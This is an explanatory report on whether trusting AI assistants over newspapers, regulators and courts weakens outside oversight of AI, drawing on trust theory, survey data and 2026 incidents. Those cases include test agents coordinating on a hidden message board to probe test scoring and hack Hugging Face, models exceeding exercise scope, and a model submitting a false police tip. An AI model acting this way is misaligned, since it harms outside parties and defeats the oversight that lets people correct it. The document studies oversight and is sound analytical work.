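# Whether trusting AI assistants over institutions weakens human oversight of AI

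## What is meant by trust, institutions and oversight

AI assistants are chatbots and agents, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer questions in ordinary language. People increasingly ask them questions they once took to experts, journalists and public bodies. Some of these people and institutions also examine AI systems and the companies that build them, and they may need the public's attention and confidence to do it well. Writers in philosophy, law and game theory have each addressed part of the question of whether trust in AI assistants could weaken outside control over AI.

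Suppose a woman is thinking of giving a new AI agent access to her email and bank card. A newspaper has investigated the product, and a consumer regulator has published findings about the company that makes it. She reads neither and instead asks the assistant on her phone whether the agent is safe. It tells her in four sentences that the agent is safe if she sets a spending limit, and she connects the card.

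### Depending on what other people know

Like everybody else, she could hardly have tested the agent herself. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) listed things he believed without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor, that nuclear power plants were not safe enough. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, since life is short and much of the evidence is accessible only to people with long training.

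In Hardwig's account, an expert has good reasons for believing a claim, and a layperson who lacks those reasons has good reasons for thinking that the expert has them. The layperson's reasons concern the expert's training and inquiry, so they add nothing to the case for the claim itself. A chain of people who defer to one another must therefore end with someone who has the evidence. Experts also defer to one another. Hardwig discusses a particle-physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it.

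B can check the expert only up to a point. Good questions will expose the more obvious quacks, but beyond that B has to ask other experts. The formula then becomes that B has good grounds for relying on a second expert, C, who has good grounds for relying on A about p. B still depends on experts, though in a more refined way. Insisting on independent judgment everywhere would leave B with cruder and less reliable beliefs. This leaves open whom B should rely on and who checks that source.

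Hardwig allows laypeople some grounds for refusing to defer to an expert. The expert may have a stake in the outcome, may be lying, or may be covering for colleagues. These grounds matter more for laypeople than for the expert's peers, who can detect a colleague's bias by testing the arguments. If the assistant on the woman's phone comes from the company that sells the agent, she has a reason of this kind to doubt the assistant's answer. She cannot test the answer as a peer could, but an independent examiner can do so for her.

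Whether an assistant can stand in A's place is disputed, because it may not have beliefs or reasons. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google extend Hardwig's point about dependence on scientists and journalists to AI agents. They set the dispute aside on the grounds that a system can give justified outputs if it reliably tracks the truth, regardless of what it understands. That seems enough for judging whether a user's reliance is reasonable. But the condition on chains still applies. An answer about a product's safety record normally rests on somebody's tests, complaint files or reporting, and if nobody does that work, the assistant has nothing sound to pass on.

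### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Epistemic reliance means forming beliefs or acting on what a source says without establishing for oneself that it is true. The woman relied on the assistant, and she would have relied on the newspaper in the same way had she read it. A source is trustworthy if it deserves the trust people place in it. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, separate trustworthiness from the attitude of trust and from trusting behaviour, and their review of the psychology shows that attitude and behaviour can differ in both directions. Some people say they trust an AI system but never use it. In one cross-cultural study, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet shifted their judgments about equally on the advice of either.

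Much of this vocabulary comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability, and treats reliance as behaviour that may follow from it. For example, an operator can trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. The paper also gives the standard account of calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty overtrusted a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators distrusted and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

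Calibrated trust rises and falls with the trustworthiness of the source. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) applies the idea to language models, the systems behind AI assistants, which sometimes produce fluent but false statements. It lists knowledge of the subject, experience with the tools and the stakes of the decision among the factors that shape a user's calibration.

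Trust can be called well calibrated only if somebody can judge whether the outputs were correct. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that calibration works where the options and outcomes are known in advance, and that researchers have applied it far beyond such problems. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI tool for the better of two paths as a storm comes in. The tool recommends the shorter one, and it is indeed shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Whether her trust was well placed has no clear answer, because "the better path" was never as well defined as "the shorter path".

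Nobody has a definitive answer to the question "Is this agent safe for me?" This is a stronger objection to measuring calibrated trust than to aiming for it. Users can still ask whether competent people have examined the system and whether they would have made its faults public. Everett and colleagues similarly call for regulation and oversight to reveal the limits of AI systems, so that people can set their trust accordingly.

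### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Many philosophers would object to the word "trust" here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes the usual philosophical account, in which trust is reliance plus some further factor, though philosophers disagree about what that factor is. The best-known test is Annette Baier's, that we can feel betrayed when someone we trusted fails us but merely disappointed when an alarm clock does. Baier took the further factor to be reliance on the other person's goodwill, while Russell Hardin took it to be the trusted person's interest in maintaining the relationship.

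Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, tests AI against three accounts of trust. On the rational account, to trust is to predict that the other party will perform. AI can be trusted in this sense, but Ryan argues that such trust is only reliance. AI fails the other two accounts, because the affective account requires goodwill and the normative account requires a party that can answer for what it ought to do. Ryan also worries that talk of trustworthy AI shifts responsibility away from the people who build and deploy it. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" (quoted in *Keep Trusting*).

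People still treat assistants as things they can trust, even though these arguments about the concept of trust may be right. Everett and colleagues cite an early study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but unnatural to say "I trust the moon".

A more practical definition avoids the quarrel over motives. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, define trust as reduced monitoring: one party checks another less often once the other has behaved well enough for long enough. They had two complaints about earlier work. Game theorists tended to equate trust with cooperating, which confuses a cause with its result. Psychological definitions appealed to inner states that an observer often cannot read, in people or in machines. Checking, by contrast, is something people visibly do or stop doing. The idea goes back to the sociologist Niklas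 Luhmann, for whom trust spares people the labour of working out everything that might go wrong. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, apply it to users of AI. A user can check by verifying an answer, or by finding out how regulators audited the system, and a user who adopts a system without doing either differs from one who adopts it and keeps looking. (Both groups build the definition into models of how trust spreads.)

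Philosophers and game theorists both connect trust with reduced monitoring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, perhaps beyond some threshold, the more one monitors a person, the less one trusts them. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) identifies the absence of monitoring as essential to the philosophical accounts it reviews. Game theorists define trust as reduced monitoring and leave out motive, which is the disputed element of the philosophical accounts.

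Defining trust as reliance on a source combined with reduced checking of it is also more useful for a question about oversight. The definition applies in the same way to a chatbot, a newspaper and a regulator, so one can ask whether people have shifted their trust from one to another. It is directly relevant to the institutions that do the checking, whose position does not depend on whether a chatbot can feel goodwill. It also largely answers Ryan's worry about responsibility, because a user can stop checking an assistant without the assistant deserving that trust or its maker being any less answerable.

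If trust means reduced checking, "reduced" has to mean less than the same person would check an unfamiliar source on an equally important question, because people also stop checking when they are in a hurry, do not care, or have no means to check. Surveys mostly record what people say about their trust, which is sometimes poor evidence of whether they check less.

### Institutions, and the things people trust

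A knowledge institution is an organised body that finds, tests or certifies claims, such as a newspaper, a university, a professional body or a regulator. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) point to norms as what makes an institution more than a group of experts. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes these as norms of hierarchy that make people accountable and norms of independence that keep out corruption, together with knowledge handed down across generations. Hartzog and Silbey also hold, in a passage quoted by the blog Curmudgucation (2026), that an institution can last only if people both inside and outside it believe in its mission and competence.

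Their conclusion goes much further, calling current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", chiefly because, they argue, AI erodes expertise, cuts decision-making short and isolates people from one another. One can accept the condition about outside belief without accepting this conclusion.

To trust any of these bodies is to trust it to do something in particular, so trust has the form "A trusts B to do X". In the woman's case, B could be at least four things. She may trust the assistant's answers, the company behind the assistant, the regulator or the press, and she may trust one without trusting another. The pollster Ipsos, whose results appear in Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026), asks separately whether respondents trust AI not to discriminate, trust people not to discriminate, and trust that companies using AI will protect personal data. Trust in one of these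 may also depend on trust in another. *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) argues that members of the public mostly do not choose the AI systems they are subject to, cannot judge so many one by one, and will come to trust AI only if a robust system of regulation protects them from harm. If so, public trust in AI rests partly on regulators, and an assistant that displaced them would remove part of the basis for trust in itself.

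### Three hard cases

Suppose a man has an assistant summarise a regulator's long report on a chatbot for teenagers. He relies on the regulator for facts about the chatbot and on the assistant for an accurate account of the report. If he would reject the summary on learning that it contradicted the report, he still trusts the regulator as much as before, although he has added some trust in the assistant because he never opens the report. The regulator has lost a reader, which may or may not matter to it. But if, after a year of summaries, he no longer notices which body made the findings and just asks the assistant for the answer, his trust has shifted to the assistant, even though it still draws on the regulator's work.

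Another user trusts her chatbot but not the company that makes it. This is apparently common. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports the same split among people surveyed worldwide in 2025. The combination is coherent for a recipe or a point of grammar, because the company gains nothing from a wrong answer. It is harder to justify when she asks whether the company's new agent is safe. The company trained the chatbot and profits from a reassuring reply, so Hardwig's reason for refusing to defer applies fully. If she accepts the reply unchecked, she has shifted her trust to the chatbot on that question, whatever she tells a pollster about the company. She still trusts the press as much as before if she turns to a newspaper instead.

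The last user is an analyst who consults an assistant all day and opens the sources behind most of its answers. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls the extreme form of this "reliance without trust". Her reliance on the assistant has grown much more than her trust in it. The pattern may be spreading. In *AI Trust Report 2026*, published by the polling company Morning Consult, Laughlin (2026) found that trust in AI was declining even as usage rose, though such figures don't measure how often people check the answers. The analyst still relies on institutions if she checks answers against the regulator's filings and the newspaper's reports, but not if she only asks a second assistant, though she may be just as careful.

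### Oversight

Oversight is the examination of AI systems and their makers by outsiders who have some power to get faults corrected. A company's own safety team does not provide it, because the team is not outside the company. Neither does a critic who has never examined the system, or a user who catches a wrong answer but cannot make the company correct the product. The power need not be legal. A newspaper cannot order a change as a court can, but it can embarrass a company into making one. Overseers are the people and bodies that do this work, including regulators, courts, independent evaluators, researchers and journalists. "Human oversight" can also mean, more narrowly, an operator's supervision of a single AI system at work, which could remain sound even if outside examination declined.

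### The argument in five premises

A newspaper that investigates AI companies is an overseer, and it is also a source that readers may abandon for an assistant. The argument that trust in assistants weakens oversight depends on this double role, and it needs all five of the premises below. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, supposing that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole set about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵). If any premise is false, oversight would not be weakened in this particular way, but it could still be weakened in others, such as through the damage that Hartzog and Silbey expect AI to do to the way institutions work.

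1. *Outside institutions check AI, and their checks depend partly on the public's reliance on them.* This is false if nobody outside the companies examines AI to any effect. It is also false if the overseers draw all their strength from elsewhere, as a regulator might that has secure funding and the legal power to demand documents, and that hardly anyone reads.

2. *People are moving that reliance to assistants.* Heavy use of assistants does not establish this. The premise fails if people mainly want help with code, letters and recipes, or if they put questions of fact to an assistant and then do not believe or act on what comes back.

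3. *The move takes reliance away from institutions and does not merely add a source.* Here the evidence has to distinguish substitution, in which trust in AI rises because trust in institutions falls, or at the same time, from carry-over, in which trust in institutions spreads to AI and the two rise and fall together. If people who take up assistants go on reading and consulting as much as before, the premise is false.

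4. *The loss weakens the checks.* An institution could lose readers and keep its money, its access to AI companies and its authority over them. The premise is false if that is what generally happens, or if the people who leave were never the ones whose support made companies respond.

5. *Nothing else makes up for the loss.* Several things might. Distrust of AI companies could keep up the demand for regulation among people who no longer read about it, AI systems could take over some of the checking, or users could come to practise conditional trust, using an AI system only when they know that its overseers are doing their job. The premise is false if any of these, alone or together, restores as much scrutiny as the institutions lose.

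## Who checks AI companies, and what the checkers need from the public

The first premise is that outsiders check AI companies and that their checks depend partly on the public relying on them. Events in 2026 leave little doubt that outsiders do check these companies. It is harder to say how much they need the public, because newspapers need readers to believe them, while prosecutors mostly need courts to enforce their subpoenas.

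### From a break-in to a lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI reported that the agents had acted on their own to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test.

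OpenAI then let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, send two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored, not to steal the answers. OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day, August 26. The company had also engaged the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings for that report.

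California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, an investigation with subpoena power roughly tripled the number of incidents known outside the company.

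No court has ruled on any of this, and OpenAI may have had reasons to consider many of the 80 too minor to publish. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesperson said the suit singled OpenAI out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the detailed and independent reports published since the attack.

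OpenAI had started repairs well before the subpoena. In August it described more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. By then its agents had harmed another company and the incident had been public for weeks, so it is hard to say how much of this work was due to the publicity.

### Evaluators and academics

METR had far more access than most outsiders get. OpenAI gave METR's investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and they also analysed more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. But METR could not compel OpenAI to do anything. OpenAI set the dates and subject of the investigation, and could remove any non-public information from the public report except the broad terms of the engagement. It also allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in that report, compared with over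 a hundred in METR's private report to the company. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

The larger limit was the investigation's scope. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, lists what the agreement left out in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise went, and whether the company's own investigation and remedies were adequate. A regulator would probably want to know those things first.

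METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. Its work also relies on good relationships with companies. METR wrote that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected its judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the terms. The reader wanted legislation that would force companies, after sufficiently severe incidents, to grant access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States.

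Even so, preparing for an outside review can reveal faults. On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the company's explanation that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of some 481 million transcripts, which found no further cases as serious. Anthropic also installed a system that blocks a model's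 attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a human, as it explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

An evaluator needs somebody to care about its findings, because otherwise a company loses little by ignoring them. That audience can be small. In its complaint, California gives the number of attacking agents as about 700, the figure METR had published in August. A prosecutor's office, a few reporters and the safety staff of other AI companies may be enough readers for such a report.

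Academics have less access but more independence. They can test any product on sale and publish the results without the maker's permission. But the main model behind the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no university laboratory could have examined it. Academics also cannot compel a company to do anything, so, like evaluators, they need somebody with more power to act on their findings. They also need research money from the public, much of it through taxes.

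### Government testing institutes

On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that it had found a problem in one of its hacking exercises. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had gone beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside an independent report. The institute was partly to blame because it had deliberately left internet access on, its normal practice at the time. It has since stopped doing so.

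The institute's version of the model had the usual cyber safeguards switched off, unlike the public version. Public opinion played no visible part in what happened between the discovery and the company's response. An institute like this needs a government willing to pay for it and companies willing to share their models much more than it needs ordinary people to believe its reports.

The United States government has used harder methods. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The withdrawal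 shows that a government can take a product off the market even if its users have never heard of the office responsible.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

Sometimes the company finds the fault itself, and outsiders learn of it only when the company tells them. On July 18 Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages (Associated Press, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). One page was on a Philadelphia police site for tips about unsolved murders. The model submitted a tip that began "I may have information regarding this case" and left the name and contact fields blank (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026).

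Anthropic told the police on October 7, eighty-one days later. On October 9, CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reported the department's statement, and Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company grouped the episodes into four kinds, including submitting sensitive forms and working around restrictions on data. It called the real-world impact minimal and named none of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies.

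The Philadelphia police identified themselves as the department that had received a false tip about an unsolved murder from Anthropic's AI. They called the incident "unacceptable" and urged AI companies to take all the steps needed to restrict their models, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder*. Police officials also met Anthropic's representatives, according to Rosenberg (2026), *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*.

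A police department can complain, but it has no authority over how a company in San Francisco tests its models. The White House had more authority, and within days a new presidential task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately and remedy them. Anthropic restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. The company had briefed the White House on the cases, so officials might have acted even if no newspaper had covered the story.

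### Regulators and legislatures

The main federal regulator in these cases is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. On October 14 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, the agency demanded documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. It also planned to make top executives testify.

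These are strong powers to see inside a company, but the agency can use them only for certain purposes. The FTC investigates conduct that harms consumers and that it could call unfair or deceptive. It has no general authority to decide that a model is too dangerous to build. Given these limits, it makes sense to include marketing materials, because a company that disclosed the risks it took may be harder to pursue than one that promised safety.

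Public pressure may have helped prompt the FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the investigation began amid scrutiny of incidents the companies had not previously disclosed. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the subpoenas came amid mounting public concern. The timing fits that explanation, but the FTC's chair also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, and the administration had its own reasons to be annoyed after Claude visited government websites.

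Consumer agencies do need ordinary people to complain, because the power to demand documents is of little use to an official who doesn't know that anything has gone wrong. Newer laws reduce this need by requiring companies to report incidents themselves. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) covers the state rules in California and New York, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) the Illinois audits, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) the European delays.

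| Law | Dates | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days; the law protects whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; fines reach $1 million for a first violation |
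| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 | Large developers undergo annual independent audits |
| EU AI Act | Duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 | Requirements for AI in sensitive uses, such as hiring |

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of these developers, so outside examination there will no longer depend on an invitation like the one METR received. The value of the audits will depend largely on what the auditors may see and publish. In Europe, the delay applies to products for sensitive uses, while the Act deals with the general-purpose models behind AI assistants in a separate chapter.

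Legislators need votes, so they depend on the public more directly than any agency does. Very few citizens will read the safety frameworks that legislators require companies to publish, but legislators do not need them to.

### Courts

A court can order a company to hand over documents, change its practices and pay, but only after somebody sues. In 2025 a family sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then spoke with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about that case and other reports of harm to children. In September 2025 Bonta said he was "encouraged" by what the company had done since the suit, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The company was making changes before any judgment, so the filing itself seems to have had an effect.

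By the time Bonta's encouragement ended, other states had already acted. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* calls the suit the first such case by a state. By November at least eight states were suing over harm from the chatbot.

The remedies in California's suit depend heavily on the judge. Bonta asks for $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But a court might count violations differently, and Bonta also wants the company to surrender profits and obey court orders on its future conduct. Those orders, more than the money, would probably change how OpenAI tests its agents.

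Courts depend more on plaintiffs and witnesses than on public approval. To sue, a family has to connect a harm with a product and think a lawsuit is worth the trouble, but it does not have to follow the courts' work or think well of them in general.

### Journalists and whistleblowers

Reporters can't force companies to hand over documents, so they rely on leaks, public documents, and what companies let slip. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) compared the company's report with a talk OpenAI staff had given at Black Hat, a security conference. In the talk, the staff traced the activity leading up to the breach to May, well before the period OpenAI had allowed METR to investigate. Curi learned the scope of the FTC's subpoenas from an unnamed person familiar with them.

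The press checks AI companies almost entirely by influencing other people. Exposure hurts a company if customers leave, investors worry, politicians ask questions or staff are ashamed. Unlike evaluators and agencies, newspapers also need readers for their income. Journalists therefore have the most to lose of all the overseers if people take their questions to an assistant.

A whistleblower may see everything that matters and still have no power to correct it. California's SB 53 offers legal protection, but an employee also has to believe that a reporter or an official will protect their identity and act on what they reveal. Whistleblowing therefore depends on trust in an overseer, but from a few well-placed people rather than the public. Tips can also come from outside a company, and they need not pass through an overseer. In April 2026, one led Anthropic to confirm that a few contractors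 had been using its models, including a highly capable unreleased one, beyond their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the access route had been open for several weeks, and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

### Which checks depend on trust

A check is trust-dependent if it would stop working if the public stopped believing the overseer or acting on its findings. Trust-independent checks would still work because they rely on legal power or technical access. Most overseers use both kinds. The FTC, for instance, can compel testimony, and it can also warn consumers about a product, but a warning achieves nothing if consumers ignore it.

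| Check | What gives it force | What happens if the public stops listening |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings to consumers | Users who change their behaviour | It fails |
| Press exposure | Readers, and people who fear what readers will do | It loses much of its force, unless officials and investors still read |
| Published evaluations and academic studies | Customers, officials and companies that act on them | It loses its hold on customers but can still inform officials and companies |
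| Complaints, tips and private lawsuits | Legal power or company action, once somebody comes forward | Fewer cases begin |
| Subpoenas, fines and court orders | Law | It continues for now |
| Government testing | Access to models, by agreement or by law | It continues for now |
| Compulsory incident reports and audits | Law | It continues for now |

In the 2026 cases, checks that don't depend on public trust produced most of what outsiders could not have obtained just by asking. This is evidence against a strong version of the first premise, in which oversight would collapse if the public stopped listening. But the premise as worded is only that the checks depend partly on the public, which is true.

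Oversight that depends on public trust matters most where the law is unlikely to force a company to act. Many faults in an assistant break no law, or none that a prosecutor would spend a year on. A company may still fix them if it expects users to read about them and leave. The woman who asked her phone whether an agent was safe put no such pressure on the company, because she never saw what the newspaper or the regulator had found. But much of an AI company's income may come from businesses whose security staff do read such reports, so one inattentive consumer weakens oversight less than one inattentive corporate buyer.

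### Budgets and elections

Checks that don't depend on trust may still depend indirectly on the public. Bonta holds an elected office, Congress funds the FTC, the British government funds its testing institute, and legislators passed all the state laws in the table. If the public stopped caring what AI companies do, legislators could cut the budgets and amend the laws.

This would take time, because a statute stays in force until somebody repeals it and a court order binds a company regardless of the next election. Enforcement can weaken sooner, since officials choose which cases to bring and a new attorney general could drop the California suit without any change in the law. Legislators can also postpone duties that haven't yet taken effect, as the European Union did.

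In elections, support for oversight depends on voters wanting AI companies checked. Voters don't need to trust the FTC or know that METR exists, and they can even think poorly of the people who do the checking. Someone who thinks AI companies are reckless can still vote for a candidate who promises to sue them, and polls have found wide public concern about AI.

But voters have to learn what the companies have done. Hardly any of them will read California's complaint, so they will hear about the 80 incidents from a news report, from somebody who read one, or from an assistant that draws on the same reporting. If assistants pass on such news accurately, elections can still check the companies even when fewer people read newspapers. If assistants leave it out, or users never think to ask, public concern could fade while the faults continue. The indirect dependence is therefore real, but it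 is weaker and takes effect more slowly than a newspaper's dependence on its readers.

### Weaknesses that assistants did not cause

Some gaps in oversight would exist even if nobody used chatbots. The most serious is that overseers depend on companies to tell them what happened. The Philadelphia police did not know that an AI model had written to them until Anthropic said so. Anthropic took until August to find an incident from January, and OpenAI's public incident count was about a third of the number that California alleges. The new reporting laws are an improvement because they require disclosure, but a company can report only what it has noticed. When officials receive no report, they cannot easily tell whether the company is careful or isn't looking for incidents.

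Penalties are another weak point. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough for the law to cover. A court order or a forced withdrawal is a far more serious threat, but it depends on officials being willing to use it.

The American testing framework has the opposite fault. The government has shown that it can act forcefully, but outsiders cannot judge how well it tests. In early November 2026, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, 2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Someone who wanted to use a model only if the government had tested it well could not have found out whether it had.

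## What surveys show about trust in assistants and in institutions

The second premise is that people are shifting their reliance from institutions to assistants. A widely repeated finding in its favour comes from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that collects public views on AI. In its Global Dialogues surveys, the project questioned more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds and asked how much they trusted various people and organisations. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that chatbots ranked above elected representatives, civil servants, corporations and faith leaders, and below only family doctors and public research institutions.

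### Two readings of 58 per cent

The project also writes that 58 per cent of people "trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives". Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* instead reports trust in each separately. In the fourth round, in May 2025, 58 per cent of 1,052 participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do so. Banks (2025) reports almost the same figures, 58 and 30 per cent, in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, written on behalf of Prolific, which recruited the participants.

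The 58 per cent figure is the share of people who trust their chatbot, and it is about twice the share who trust their representatives. The project had people rate each actor separately, and it normally publishes the shares who trust and distrust each one. For example, Agnew, its research director, reports that 56.6 per cent trust chatbots and 15.5 per cent distrust them, while 44.2 per cent trust faith and community leaders.

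If 58 per cent trust their chatbot and 28 per cent trust their representatives, at least 30 per cent must trust the chatbot but not the representatives. The share who trust their chatbot more could be far higher, since people who trust both or neither may still favour one, but it can't be calculated from the two totals. The Collective Intelligence Project came closer to a direct comparison when it asked whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives. The project's post *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports that 38 per cent agreed over three rounds. The same post puts trust in chatbots over those rounds at 50 per cent, and the project's summary of the year puts it at 55, so 58 is at the high end of the project's own results.

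### What "act in your best interests" measures

A question about acting in someone's best interests is about loyalty, which is close to the goodwill that Annette Baier thought essential to trust, and has little to do with accuracy. A patient may be sure that her sister has her best interests at heart and still check the sister's advice about a drug dose. She may also take the dose from a printed leaflet without wondering whether the manufacturer cares about her. Someone who says yes to the project's question may therefore check a chatbot's answers as carefully as before.

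The question also favors chatbots over politicians, because a chatbot deals with one user at a time and seldom has to disappoint one person for another's sake. Representatives have to weigh each constituent's interests against everybody else's, and they vote for taxes that some constituents will resent. The philosopher Jeff Sebo makes a similar point in CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026), saying that chatbots focus entirely on one user and can seem neutral, while politicians often appear distant and self-interested. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) calls the comparison "a bit of an apples-to-oranges" one.

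Project Liberty's *Five AI paradoxes* (2026) reports that participants often said they trusted a chatbot because it had no agenda, ambition or obvious reason to mislead them. That reason does not hold for questions about the chatbot's maker.

The ranking is mixed news for oversight. Participants still trust chatbots less than public research institutions, which employ many of the academics who test AI systems, but more than civil servants, who staff the regulators. However, participants rating civil servants were probably thinking of a tax office or permit desk rather than a consumer protection agency's AI investigators.

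### Who answers online surveys

The project describes its participants as a representative sample of the globe. Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, tested that description from within the project. His index compares the make-up of a sample with that of the world's population:

GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of the sample that belongs to group i, such as young women in India, and qᵢ is that group's share of the world's population. The score ranges from 0, when the sample and the population have no group in common, to 1, when they match perfectly. The seven rounds averaged 0.99 on gender alone, but 0.34 on groups defined by country, gender and age together. There are about 2,700 of these combined groups, so even an ideal sample of 1,000 people would score only about 0.79.

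Analysts can correct for the mismatch by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups, though this reduces precision. After weighting, a typical round of about 1,000 people is as precise as a random sample of 189. The fourth round was slightly more precise, equivalent to a random sample of 233. With a random sample of 233, a result of 58 per cent has a margin of error of about six points, compared with three for the full thousand. The 30-point gap between chatbots and representatives is still much larger than sampling error would explain.

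A more serious problem, which weighting cannot fix, is that people who join an online panel may differ from neighbours of the same age and sex who don't. Too few rural people took part in the Global Dialogues, and where participants were hard to find, Prolific let people from any country in a region join, first come, first served.

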